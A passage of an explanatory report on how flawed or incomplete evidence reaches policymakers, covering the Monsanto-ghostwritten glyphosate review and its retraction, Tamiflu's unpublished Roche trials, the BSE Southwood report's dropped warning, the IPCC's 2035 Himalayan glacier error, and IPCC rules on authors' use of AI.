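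Monsanto's part in writing the 2000 review became public in 2017, when a lawsuit over Roundup and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, led to the release of internal emails. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes an email in which an employee proposed to save money on a new paper "by us doing the writing", while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

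The emails did little damage to the review's reputation. Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced its citations for a study in *Environmental Science & Policy* (2025). They found that it was among the most cited 0.1% of articles on glyphosate. Research papers, policy documents and Wikipedia articles continued to cite it without criticism after 2017. According to DTN's *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (2025), regulators had relied on it too, including the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used it in assessments to approve glyphosate.

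Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that he had received no earlier complaint. The editors investigated for a month and published the retraction in November. Van den Berg objected that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without being credited as authors, and that Monsanto might have made undisclosed payments to the named authors.

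He also criticised the choice of evidence. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, from a group that campaigns against the pesticide industry, quotes his finding that the conclusions on cancer rested "solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto". Other long-term studies were available, and the review ignored them. The invented search for twelve studies in this report's opening section had the same flaw, except that here readers could not open the main sources either. (The makers of the flu drug Tamiflu also left reviewers without unpublished trials.)

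Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the review's acknowledgements had appropriately described Monsanto's involvement. The acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions", but a reader would be unlikely to guess from this that employees had drafted the text. Williams's college said in 2017 that it found no evidence that he had broken its policy on ghostwriting. Kroes and Munro had died by then.

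In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, the toxicologists Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues call for the journal to reinstate the review. The group of 66 argues that nobody had shown a scientific weakness that justified retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Van den Berg refused their request. Their objection has some force, because ghostwriting doesn't make a conclusion false. But a review's value to a regulator depends largely on trust in whoever chose and weighed the studies, and readers of this one did not know who that was.

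### Is glyphosate safe?

Van den Berg wrote that the retraction took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA maintains that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, while IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified it in 2015 as "probably carcinogenic to humans". As with the drinks, they disagree partly because they ask different questions and use different studies. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer, and uses only public evidence. Regulators ask whether it is likely to do so at the doses people receive, and also use companies' unpublished studies.

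The United States is reviewing its position on glyphosate. A federal appeals court overturned the EPA's safety decision in 2022 because the agency had not adequately considered the risks, and Food Safety Magazine reports that a new decision was due in 2026. Gillam (2026) reports in *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* that the EPA and the health department expanded their review in September.

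In November 2026 a federal health institute published three documents on glyphosate. Environmental health advocates hope the documents will push the EPA to change its position, according to SEJ's *Federal Scientists Flag New Cancer Concerns With Common Herbicide* (2026). But Health Nerd argues in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) that the documents contain no new data and provide little support for a link with cancer.

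Retracting one review does little to weaken the regulators' case, which draws on many others. The publisher Taylor & Francis is now investigating two of those, a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim. The EPA cited both in 2018, and Kaurov told Retraction Watch that both arguably mattered more to regulators than the 2000 review. Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 paper, and a co-author of the 2015 review stands by its integrity. Bayer calls the allegations "absurd" and notes that the 2015 review listed a Monsanto employee as an author.

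According to SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026), an EPA memo that *Mother Jones* obtained shows that the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the 2013 paper. The EPA told nobody and kept relying on the paper. If the allegations are right, an official who counted these three papers as independent confirmations was partly counting the same company's opinion each time.

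### Does disclosure help?

The main disclosure rules grew out of earlier disputes over drugs and tobacco, not the glyphosate case. Medical journals adopted a common disclosure form in 2009. Since 2020, PRISMA, the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews, has included items on who funded a review, what the funder did and what competing interests the authors have. Some organisations go beyond disclosure. Cochrane does not let companies fund its reviews, and it requires at least two thirds of the authors, including the lead author, to have no relevant financial conflicts. In *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology*, Iso, Matsuo and colleagues (2018) announced that the journal would no longer consider any tobacco-funded research.

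Disclosure rules depend on authors following them. Mandrioli and colleagues looked up each review's authors in other papers, CVs and public databases, and found undisclosed conflicts in 13 of the 31 reviews they studied. Reviewers may also disclose their own funding but leave out who funded the studies they cite. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* describes several reviews, paid for by a tobacco-funded foundation, that relied on industry-funded studies without mentioning those studies' funders.

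When authors do disclose their funding, readers sometimes react, but they don't distinguish well between strong and weak studies. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when industry had funded the trial as when the government had. The doctors were more sceptical of industry trials whether they were rigorous or sloppy. This makes sense if sponsors bias results in ways that quality ratings miss, but it also leads doctors to discount good evidence.

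In another trial, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly gave some of a medical journal's peer reviewers the conflict-of-interest disclosures for the papers they were reviewing (*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*). Those reviewers rated the papers about the same as reviewers who had not seen the disclosures.

Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

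All these readers had the disclosure in front of them, but a minister reading a three-page submission usually won't. The funding statement is at the end of the journal article, and it reaches the minister only if the official or chatbot summarising the article includes it.

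## Tamiflu: a review built on unpublished trials

A reviewer with no ties to industry can still mislead a minister, because not every study appears in a journal. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when studies with certain results, usually favourable ones, are more likely to be published. Pharmafile's *MPs surprised and concerned over data transparency* reports that in 2014 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of British MPs who examine government spending, warned that only about half of completed trials are ever published, and that those with favourable results are about twice as likely to be.

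The effect on a reader is the same as in the invented example of twelve studies, but here even a perfect search of the journals would not find the missing trials. A meta-analysis of the published trials would not solve the problem either. It averages trial results, usually giving larger trials more weight, and produces a more precise estimate than a single trial can, but it can include only the trials the reviewer has. If a drug does nothing and mostly favourable trials are published, the meta-analysis will give a precise estimate of a benefit that doesn't exist.

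### Ten trials and a stockpile

Tamiflu is the brand name of oseltamivir, a flu drug made by the Swiss company Roche. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999. *Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations* (Kaiser et al., 2003) pooled ten Roche trials with 3,564 participants. Among those with confirmed flu, 4.6% of people on Tamiflu developed a chest complication that led to antibiotics, compared with 10.3% on placebo. The claim that Tamiflu kept people out of hospital rested on 27 admissions, 9 among 1,350 people on Tamiflu and 18 among 1,063 on placebo.

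*Reporting bias in medical research* notes that only two of the ten trials had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The Oxford professor Carl Heneghan told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) that four Roche employees had helped write the pooled analysis.

The FDA knew about the same trials and concluded that they did not show that Tamiflu reduced complications. It made Roche say this on the label, and cited the company for claiming otherwise. But the US health department, the government's vaccine advisers and the European and Australian medicines regulators all credited Tamiflu with preventing complications or hospital admissions. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most of these claims, and perhaps all of them, to Kaiser and colleagues. An official who saw four public bodies agree would have had little reason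 to suspect that they relied on a single source.

Governments bought the drug in bulk. The United States had spent nearly $1.5 billion on its stockpile before the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Britain bought almost 40 million units between 2006 and 2013 for £424 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), and spent another £136 million on Relenza, a similar drug from GlaxoSmithKline. The NHS later had to write off £74 million of Tamiflu because it had kept poor records of how it stored the drug.

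According to the National Audit Office, the Cabinet Office acknowledged in a paper that no published evidence showed antivirals reduced deaths, and that the evidence on complications and hospital admissions was very limited. The government's scientific advisers on pandemic flu nonetheless told modellers to assume, based partly on unpublished evidence, that the drugs would cut both admissions and deaths by 40 to 50%. The Department of Health used the resulting model in its 2008 business case for a package of measures that included a larger stockpile. For the worst-case scenario, the department estimated the package's net benefit at about £32 billion a year. Richard Douglas, the finance director who approved the business case, confirmed to MPs that he had relied on clinical advice that the relevant evidence was available.

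### A question from Japan

Cochrane's reviewers had relied on the same pooled analysis in 2006. In 2009 the British government's health research funder asked them to look at Tamiflu again, and Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, asked how they had checked the eight unpublished trials. They had not checked them, and they left them out of their 2009 update. Without those trials, they could no longer support the claim about complications, and they wrote that their 2006 evidence on it "may be unreliable".

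The reviewers then tried to obtain the clinical study reports, which companies write for regulators about each trial. Each report contains the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed results, and can run to thousands of pages. Some of the trials' named authors said they had never seen the data and referred the reviewers to Roche.

Doshi and colleagues document how Roche's reasons for refusing kept changing. In October 2009 the company declined because another group was starting a similar analysis. It offered a confidentiality agreement that would have barred the reviewers from revealing that the agreement existed. That December it publicly promised full reports on the ten trials "within the coming days", but it sent only about 3,200 pages, without the trial protocols. In April 2011 it told the reviewers, "You have all the detail you need".

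Regulators could not fill all the gaps. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) released tens of thousands of pages in 2011, but it lacked the full reports on at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. The head of Britain's medicines regulator still told MPs in 2014 that he was confident regulators had seen all the relevant data. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost, had no legal power to demand trial data. It relied on a declaration from the company's British medical director, who might not have known about research done abroad.

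Roche agreed to hand over its reports in April 2013, after campaigning by the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and others. PMLive reports that the company eventually gave Cochrane all 77.

### The 2014 review

In *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) stopped using journal articles as data and worked from more than 160,000 pages of study reports and regulators' comments. Their formal analysis covered 46 placebo-controlled trials of Tamiflu and Relenza, 20 of which tested Tamiflu on a total of 9,623 people.

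| Outcome in adults | Tamiflu compared with placebo |
|---|---|
| Time until symptoms first eased | 6.3 days instead of 7 (16.8 hours less) |
| Hospital admissions | No clear difference (0.15 percentage points, give or take nearly 1) |
| Pneumonia, mostly without an X-ray or lab test | 1 fewer case per 100 people treated |
| Nausea | 1 more case per 28 people treated |
| Vomiting | 1 more case per 22 people treated |
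| Flu with symptoms, when people took the drug to prevent it | 1 fewer case per 33 people |
| Psychiatric problems, when people took the drug to prevent flu | 1 more case per 94 people |

The pneumonia result is weaker than it looks, because none of the trials defined pneumonia and the benefit was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

The 2006 reviewers followed a sound method, combining randomised, placebo-controlled trials, and nobody has shown that Kaiser and colleagues miscalculated. The pooled result included the unpublished trials, so this was not the simplest kind of publication bias. But for eight of the ten trials, outsiders had only the figures that Kaiser and colleagues chose to report, and repeating the meta-analysis would have reproduced any problems in those figures.

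One choice was to base the headline results on people with confirmed flu. Among the roughly 1,150 other participants, who had similar symptoms but no confirmed infection, Tamiflu made little difference to complications or hospital admissions. A careful reader could have learned this from the abstract.

Roche's method of confirming infections created a subtler problem. Roche counted some patients as infected because their antibodies had risen fourfold, but people on Tamiflu were less likely to have such a rise. Suppose two people with flu go to hospital, one on placebo whose antibodies have risen fourfold and one on Tamiflu whose antibodies haven't because of the drug. If no other test detects the virus, the analysis includes only the placebo patient's admission.

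### The case for Tamiflu

Roche called the 2014 review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. Roche also complained that Cochrane had not used the patient-level data the company had supplied.

Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, used data on individual patients from nine published and unpublished Roche trials with 4,328 participants. Among adults with confirmed flu, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by 21%, or about a day. It also reduced hospital admissions and complications that needed antibiotics.

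Roche paid for this analysis through an unrestricted grant to a foundation called MUGAS. CEBM, an evidence-based medicine centre at Oxford, quotes the paper's statement that neither Roche nor MUGAS had a role in the analysis or the decision to publish. Two of the four authors declared other industry ties. Arnold Monto had received fees from Roche, and Richard Whitley had received travel funding from Roche and fees as a board member of Gilead, which developed Tamiflu.

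The funding doesn't explain the disagreement very well. According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Cochrane analysed everyone who took the drug, whether or not they had flu, whereas Dobson and colleagues analysed people with and without flu separately and found a benefit only in those with confirmed infections. Cochrane's result is more useful to a doctor who treats feverish patients without testing them, unless most of those patients have flu, as might happen at the height of a pandemic. In that case, the result from Dobson and colleagues is more useful, but the problem with antibodies affects their analysis too.

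Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, told MPs that the Cochrane review underestimated the drug for this reason. She added that the review covered seasonal flu, while the stockpile was for a pandemic in which nobody would have immunity and a vaccine would take at least six months. That is a fair argument for buying some of the drug as a precaution, but it does not justify assuming a 40 to 50% cut in deaths.

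In *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023) tested the claim about hospital admissions using a method closer to Roche's. They counted only people with confirmed flu, but added trials that Roche had not sponsored, for 15 trials and 6,166 patients in total. The risk of admission was 21% lower with Tamiflu, but the confidence interval ran from 52% lower to 29% higher. Only 0.8% of patients in the comparison groups were admitted, so even if the 21% is right, doctors would have to treat about 600 people to prevent one admission.

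In the Roche-sponsored trials alone, Tamiflu halved hospital admissions. The estimated benefit shrank as independent trials accumulated. Hanula and colleagues suggest innocent explanations, such as modern tests that detect milder infections and a virus that has become more resistant to the drug. They conclude with moderate certainty that Tamiflu has little or no effect on admissions. The wide interval doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, particularly in high-risk patients, whom few trials studied.

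### Does Tamiflu save lives?

The British business case depended on Tamiflu preventing deaths, but too few people died in the trials of patients who were ill at home to show whether it did. In hospitals, doctors have relied mainly on observational studies. *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization* (Bai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,073 patients and found that the death rate in hospital was 1.8 percentage points lower with early Tamiflu, after adjusting for differences between the groups. But doctors choose whom to treat, and adjustment may not remove every difference. Peter Sandercock (2026), who chairs the committee that monitors the British trial RECOVERY, noted in March that a recent review of randomised trials had data on deaths from only 74 patients.

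A much larger trial then produced contrary evidence. UMC Utrecht's *REMAP-CAP finds oseltamivir ineffective in critically ill patients with influenza* reports that an international team randomly assigned 442 critically ill patients to five days of Tamiflu, ten days of it or no antiviral. More of the patients on Tamiflu died within 90 days, and the team stopped both Tamiflu arms early. Australian intensive care units were advised to pause the drug, according to Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*.

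Other specialists are more cautious. In June 2026, RECOVERY's committee reviewed the results along with its own trial's data and saw "no cogent reason" to change the trial, which still gives Tamiflu to some critically ill patients. The trial team thinks a major, previously unrecognised harm is possible but would be very surprising. The result may also not apply to people who take the drug early at home. As of December 2026, 27 years after the FDA approved Tamiflu, no large randomised trial has shown that it saves lives.

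Britain's stockpile may still have been a reasonable purchase. The National Audit Office judged that stockpiling was probably justified even under more cautious assumptions about the drug, because a severe pandemic would be very costly. It also reported that the government's model showed little added benefit from covering half the population instead of a quarter. That result depended on the drug reaching the people most at risk first, which might not be possible. Better evidence might have led ministers to buy less, or to pay for a trial in hospital patients before the 2009 pandemic.

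### Registers, study reports and wider searches

Trial registration lets reviewers see that a trial exists even if nobody publishes the results, because researchers enter it in a public register before recruiting patients. Leading medical journals have required this since 2005, after a scandal over antidepressants. The Tamiflu case later helped campaigners argue for legal duties to report results. The EU adopted such duties in 2014 and began applying them in 2022, and Britain's came into force in April 2026. Older trials remain a weak point. The Public Accounts Committee complained in 2014 that none of the proposals from regulators or industry adequately covered past trials of medicines still in use, as PLOS reports.

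Registers rarely contain enough detail to check a trial, so access to study reports matters. German researchers looked for 12 basic details about each trial, such as how it assigned patients to treatments. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, study reports gave complete information on 90% of these items, compared with 51% for register entries and 46% for journal articles. The EMA announced plans in 2010 to publish the reports behind its decisions and adopted a policy for doing so in 2014. It suspended most publication in 2018, while preparing to leave London because of Brexit, and resumed in 2023.

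Reviewers also have to look in these places, and an official or AI tool that searches only journals will miss whatever is there. Hanula and colleagues searched journal databases and two trial registers, where they found 2,352 records and seven usable studies. The other eight were unpublished Roche study reports from an open database run by the BMJ.

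## BSE and the Himalayan glaciers: errors in official scientific advice

For seven years, British ministers misled the public about mad cow disease by leaving out one sentence when they described an accurate expert report. By contrast, a guess about Himalayan glaciers gained authority as people copied it, until it appeared in one of the most heavily reviewed scientific reports in the world.

### What the Southwood report concluded

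Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British government vets identified it in November 1986, and about a year later they traced it to feed made from the remains of other animals. In 1988 the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party on what the disease meant for people. None of its four members specialised in diseases of this kind.

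The Southwood Working Party had no direct evidence on whether BSE could harm people, so it reasoned from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. Britons had lived with scrapie for more than 200 years without apparent harm, and the group thought BSE was probably scrapie that had spread to cattle through their feed. In its February 1989 report, the group called the risk to people "remote" and said BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health.

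The group added that if it was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". It also warned that a decade or more might pass before anyone could give complete reassurance, because such diseases develop slowly in people. A minister deciding how much to spend on precautions needed to know how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it was.

### Seven years without the warning

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led a public inquiry into the government's handling of BSE. In October 2000 the inquiry published its findings in 16 volumes, all of which refer to the Working Party (Centre for Scientific Archives, 2024). It found that people had come to cite Southwood's provisional opinion as if it were settled science. According to *BSE REPORT*, a *New Scientist* article reposted by GMWatch, ministers repeated the reassuring conclusion whenever anyone asked about beef, while the warning was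 "quietly buried".

| Date | Who | What they told the public about the risk | Southwood's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1989 | The Southwood Working Party | Remote | Included |
| From 1989 | Ministers answering questions about beef | BSE was unlikely to affect human health | Left out |
| May 1990 | Donald Acheson, chief medical officer | Everyone could safely eat beef, including children and hospital patients | Left out |
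| March 1993 | Kenneth Calman, Acheson's successor | Acheson's advice still held | Left out |
| December 1995 | Stephen Dorrell, health secretary | "No conceivable risk" from the beef then on sale | Left out |

Acheson was responding to the death of a cat from a disease like BSE. Nobody had recorded such a disease in a cat before, despite two centuries of scrapie, so the case suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie did not. This was a reason to doubt the comparison with scrapie that Southwood's reassurance depended on. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* reports that the inquiry criticised Keith Meldrum, the chief veterinary officer, for giving the minister the impression that the cat's death was unlikely to be connected to BSE.

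By then the safety of beef also depended on slaughterhouses properly removing brain, spinal cord and some other offal, which the government had banned from human food in November 1989. Slaughterhouse workers who kept hearing that BSE posed no danger had little reason to be careful, and the inquiry found that complacency undermined the ban for years. In 1995 inspectors were still finding pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses.

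On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told the House of Commons that scientists had identified ten people with a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease. The government's advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. Within a week, the European Union banned exports of British beef. The new form of CJD has killed 178 people in Britain.

The inquiry did not conclude that ministers had lied. According to the findings quoted by The Independent, most of those involved sincerely believed the risk was remote, but they "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude". They feared that each new piece of evidence would set off a food scare. The warning could be lost without anyone deciding to hide it if each official reused the sentence that seemed most helpful that day, much as an AI summary might drop a caveat to save space.

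The missing warning cannot fairly be blamed for all the deaths. The Working Party advised only keeping offal out of baby food, and the 1989 offal ban went well beyond that. If the advisers were right about the timing, stricter enforcement after 1989 would not have saved the first ten patients, but it would have reduced later exposure. Ministers would also have had less to retract in 1996 if they had repeated both halves of Southwood's advice.

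Phillips and his colleagues recommended that expert committees explain their reasoning and that departments keep enough expertise of their own to evaluate it. They also warned committees against watering down an assessment to avoid alarming people. The following year, the Foundation for Science and Technology (2001) held a discussion with Phillips and reported that new government codes of practice on advisory committees were welcomed.

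The inquiry's report was itself hard to absorb. Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a pathologist and one of the inquiry's three members, feared the report would become a "£26m doorstop", according to Just Food. He complained that the people handling Britain's foot and mouth outbreak in 2001 had overlooked its recommendations.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments. In the Asia chapter of its 2007 report, the IPCC said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", was "very high" if current warming continued. In the next sentence, it forecast that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

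The glaciologist Graham Cogley and three colleagues traced these claims in a letter to *Science* in January 2010. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation charity WWF. WWF had taken the forecast from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, whose source was the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. WWF credited the forecast to a report by a working group that Hasnain chaired, but that report gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The IPCC's wording also closely matched a 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*.

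The area figures came from a 1996 paper by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, who was writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350. The Himalayan glaciers cover only a few tens of thousands of square kilometres, so they could not shrink to 100,000. Cogley and colleagues calculated that the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had over the previous four decades to vanish by 2035.

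The chapter also had an arithmetic error in a table meant to show how fast the glaciers were retreating. The Pindari glacier had retreated 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966, which is 121 years, so the average was

2,840 ÷ 121 ≈ 23.5 metres a year.

The table gave 135.2 metres a year, which is what one gets by dividing by 21.

Reviewers had raised several doubts before publication. One asked how the glaciers could disappear by 2035 and still cover 100,000 square kilometres, but both claims stayed in. Hayley Fowler, a hydrologist at Newcastle University, pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the Karakoram were growing. The authors replied that they could not get hold of the papers she suggested. Japan's government asked how certain the claim about 2035 was, since "very high" was not a term on the IPCC's likelihood scale. The authors replied that they had made appropriate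 revisions, but they kept the 2035 date.

None of these three comments directly challenged the 2035 date, so the authors could answer each one without checking where it came from. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who worked on the IPCC's physical science volume, later said he had warned colleagues in 2006 that the claim was badly wrong. His warning did not lead to a correction. The physical science volume, which glacier specialists helped write, made no such claim.

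In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by the geologist V. K. Raina that questioned whether the glaciers were retreating unusually fast. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010 the IPCC's leaders acknowledged that its glacier estimates were poorly substantiated and that its standards of evidence had not been properly applied. They stood by the broader conclusion that the loss of glaciers would reduce water supplies.

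### How the IPCC checks a report

The IPCC's current chair, Jim Skea, and other specialists describe its procedures in *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a paper for two workshops held in February 2026. The IPCC has not endorsed the paper. According to the paper, a report takes three to four years and goes through the following steps.

Scientists draft an outline for each IPCC report, which governments revise and agree on. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, usually five or six nominees for each place, and the elected scientists who lead each working group choose among them. Each chapter has 10 to 20 authors, and the current assessment has 664 authors and review editors. Authors are supposed to give priority to peer-reviewed research, but they may use other sources, which is how a WWF report could be used.

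IPCC authors write a rough draft for internal comment, then a first formal draft for outside experts to review. Experts and governments review the second draft. The authors must answer every comment, either accepting it or explaining why they don't. The IPCC publishes the comments and answers once governments accept the report. Each chapter also has two or three review editors, who are not its authors. They advise on controversies and check that the authors have properly considered the comments.

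The authors also grade how sure they are of each main finding. They judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. They then combine the two into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". If they can estimate a probability, they use a separate scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

Finally, governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a meeting with the scientists who drafted it. They accept the much longer full report as a whole, without negotiating its wording. The 2035 claim was in the full report but not in the summary, so it did not go through line-by-line approval, the check to which governments pay the most attention.

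The IPCC's procedures are strongest on openness. Anyone could read the comments on the glacier paragraph and see how the authors had answered them, which is rarely possible with advice to a minister. But there are so many comments that the authors are unlikely to answer every one carefully. In the last assessment, the volume on cutting emissions received 22,000 comments from experts on one draft and 32,000 from experts and governments on the next.

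The IPCC also lacks some safeguards that systematic reviewers use. Skea and colleagues acknowledge that traditional literature reviews remain the main way to synthesize empirical climate research. Many of these reviews have no protocol, and the reviewers may search incompletely or fail to appraise the studies they find. A protocol might have required the Asia chapter's writers to define in advance what counted as evidence for a date.

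### What the 2010 review changed

In March 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. That August its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, judged the assessment process successful overall but recommended changes to how the IPCC ran itself, handled reviewers' comments and expressed uncertainty.

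The committee wanted review editors to use their full authority and to give authors a written summary of the most important issues reviewers raised, so that authors could concentrate on these and answer minor comments more briefly. This recommendation seems the most relevant to the glacier error, because the authors had answered comments about the paragraph without resolving the problem. Even after the reform, authors must still respond to every comment.

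The committee also found statements in the 2007 assessment that expressed high confidence but had little evidence behind them. It recommended that authors describe the evidence and agreement for each finding, explain how they reached their rating, and give probabilities only when the evidence was good enough. In 2010, the IPCC issued new guidance on uncertainty, which authors still use.

By the end of 2011 the IPCC had also created an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. Its tightened guidance on sources says that newspapers and magazines are generally not valid evidence. This would rule out citing *New Scientist* for the glacier claim, but a WWF report that repeated the article could still qualify. Authors must check the quality of such a report themselves, as they already had to in 2007, so the new rule would help only if someone traced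 the claim back to the magazine. The IPCC did not adopt every proposal. For example, it never appointed the executive director that the review committee wanted.

### Do governments soften the findings?

Critics of line-by-line approval argue that it gives governments a veto over inconvenient science. The best-known complaint came from Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 report on cutting emissions. At the approval meeting in Berlin, governments removed most of the summary's material on international cooperation. Stavins wrote to the IPCC's leaders that the document should perhaps be called a summary *by* policymakers. Governments also deleted figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some of them feared would affect negotiations over who should cut the most.

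Supporters reply that governments can't insert a statement the scientists consider false, because the authors must agree that the summary is still consistent with the full report. The authors may revise the full report slightly, but this is meant to keep it consistent with the approved summary. The deleted material also stayed in the full report, and Stavins did not accuse the IPCC of changing his chapter's findings. Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to disown the findings later.

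The evidence suggests that governments do delete text from IPCC summaries, but that this isn't typical. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared drafts of several summaries with the approved versions and found that the text generally grew by 17 to 53% during government review and approval. Summaries shrank where the subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. The additions weren't necessarily harmless, since a summary can become vaguer as it gets longer.

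A reader who sees only the summary still can't tell what governments removed. Someone advising a minister on international climate agreements in 2014 would have needed to open Stavins's chapter to find it. The top sheets that David Davis complained about posed a similar risk, except that here the longer document is public.

Governments can also affect what evidence is available by delaying its publication. At a meeting in October 2026, they failed for the sixth time running to agree when to publish the three main reports of the current assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many countries want all three in time for a 2028 UN review of climate action. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the loudest supporters of a later date for the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions. Opponents of the faster timetable argue that it would leave developing countries too little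 time to take part.

IISD's *IPCC-63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan* reports that many delegates at an earlier meeting worried that governments were micromanaging the IPCC's scientific leaders. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 countries agreed a budget for 2027 but again postponed the talks on timing. Skea had warned that the reports could be ready for the 2028 review only if governments agreed the timetable by the end of this year.

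### Rules on authors' use of AI

The IPCC's leaders have set rules on AI for the special report on climate change and cities, one report in the current assessment. Under guidance from October 2025, which Skea and colleagues describe, authors should not use AI to write the assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. They may use it for tasks such as searching for research, translating and organising data, if they document the use and check the output. A seven-page table sorts common uses into permitted, permitted with caution and prohibited.

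Every chapter team must declare on a form how it used AI, and support staff check all submitted text for plagiarism and signs of AI. The authors remain fully responsible for what they submit. For its latest *Global Environment Outlook*, the UN Environment Programme also barred authors from using AI-generated text directly. It went further by requiring public disclosure of any use of generative AI, and its own approval beforehand.

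Skea and colleagues justify caution partly by listing things that AI "cannot" do, such as judge whether a study is rigorous or reason about a new situation. They attribute these limits to how the systems work and don't expect gradual improvement to remove them. That claim is too strong to base rules on, given how quickly the systems are improving. A better reason to keep people in charge of the conclusions is that governments can question a named author, who has to defend a confidence rating and so needs to know how the team reached it.

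The rules also leave the riskiest step for a claim like the 2035 date mostly to the authors' diligence. Suppose an author finds the WWF report with an AI search tool, which is allowed, confirms that the report contains the date, and writes the sentence without AI. The declaration would be honest and the text would pass an AI detector, but the claim would still be false. An AI tool could also help by following the citation from WWF to *New Scientist* and reporting that it does not lead to a study.

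The pressure to use AI will probably grow. Skea and colleagues estimate that the climate literature doubles every five to six years, and think authors cannot review it all by hand. The last assessment cited about 60,000 sources, overwhelmingly in English. AI search could help authors find research in other languages, but AI systems trained mostly on English text from rich countries could make the imbalance worse.

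The IPCC held the two workshops at the University of Reading to help settle such questions. The IPCC (2026) promised that the workshops would provide "critical guidance" for the next assessment's authors. According to the university, the participants produced recommendations for the IPCC to consider. When the workshops began, it was still an open question whether the IPCC should set mandatory AI standards for all its reports or leave some choices to each author team. Skea and colleagues also asked how to stop busy authors from accepting AI output by default when it needs expert judgement, a lapse that would be hard to detect from a declaration form.

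## Trials of AI in systematic and rapid reviews

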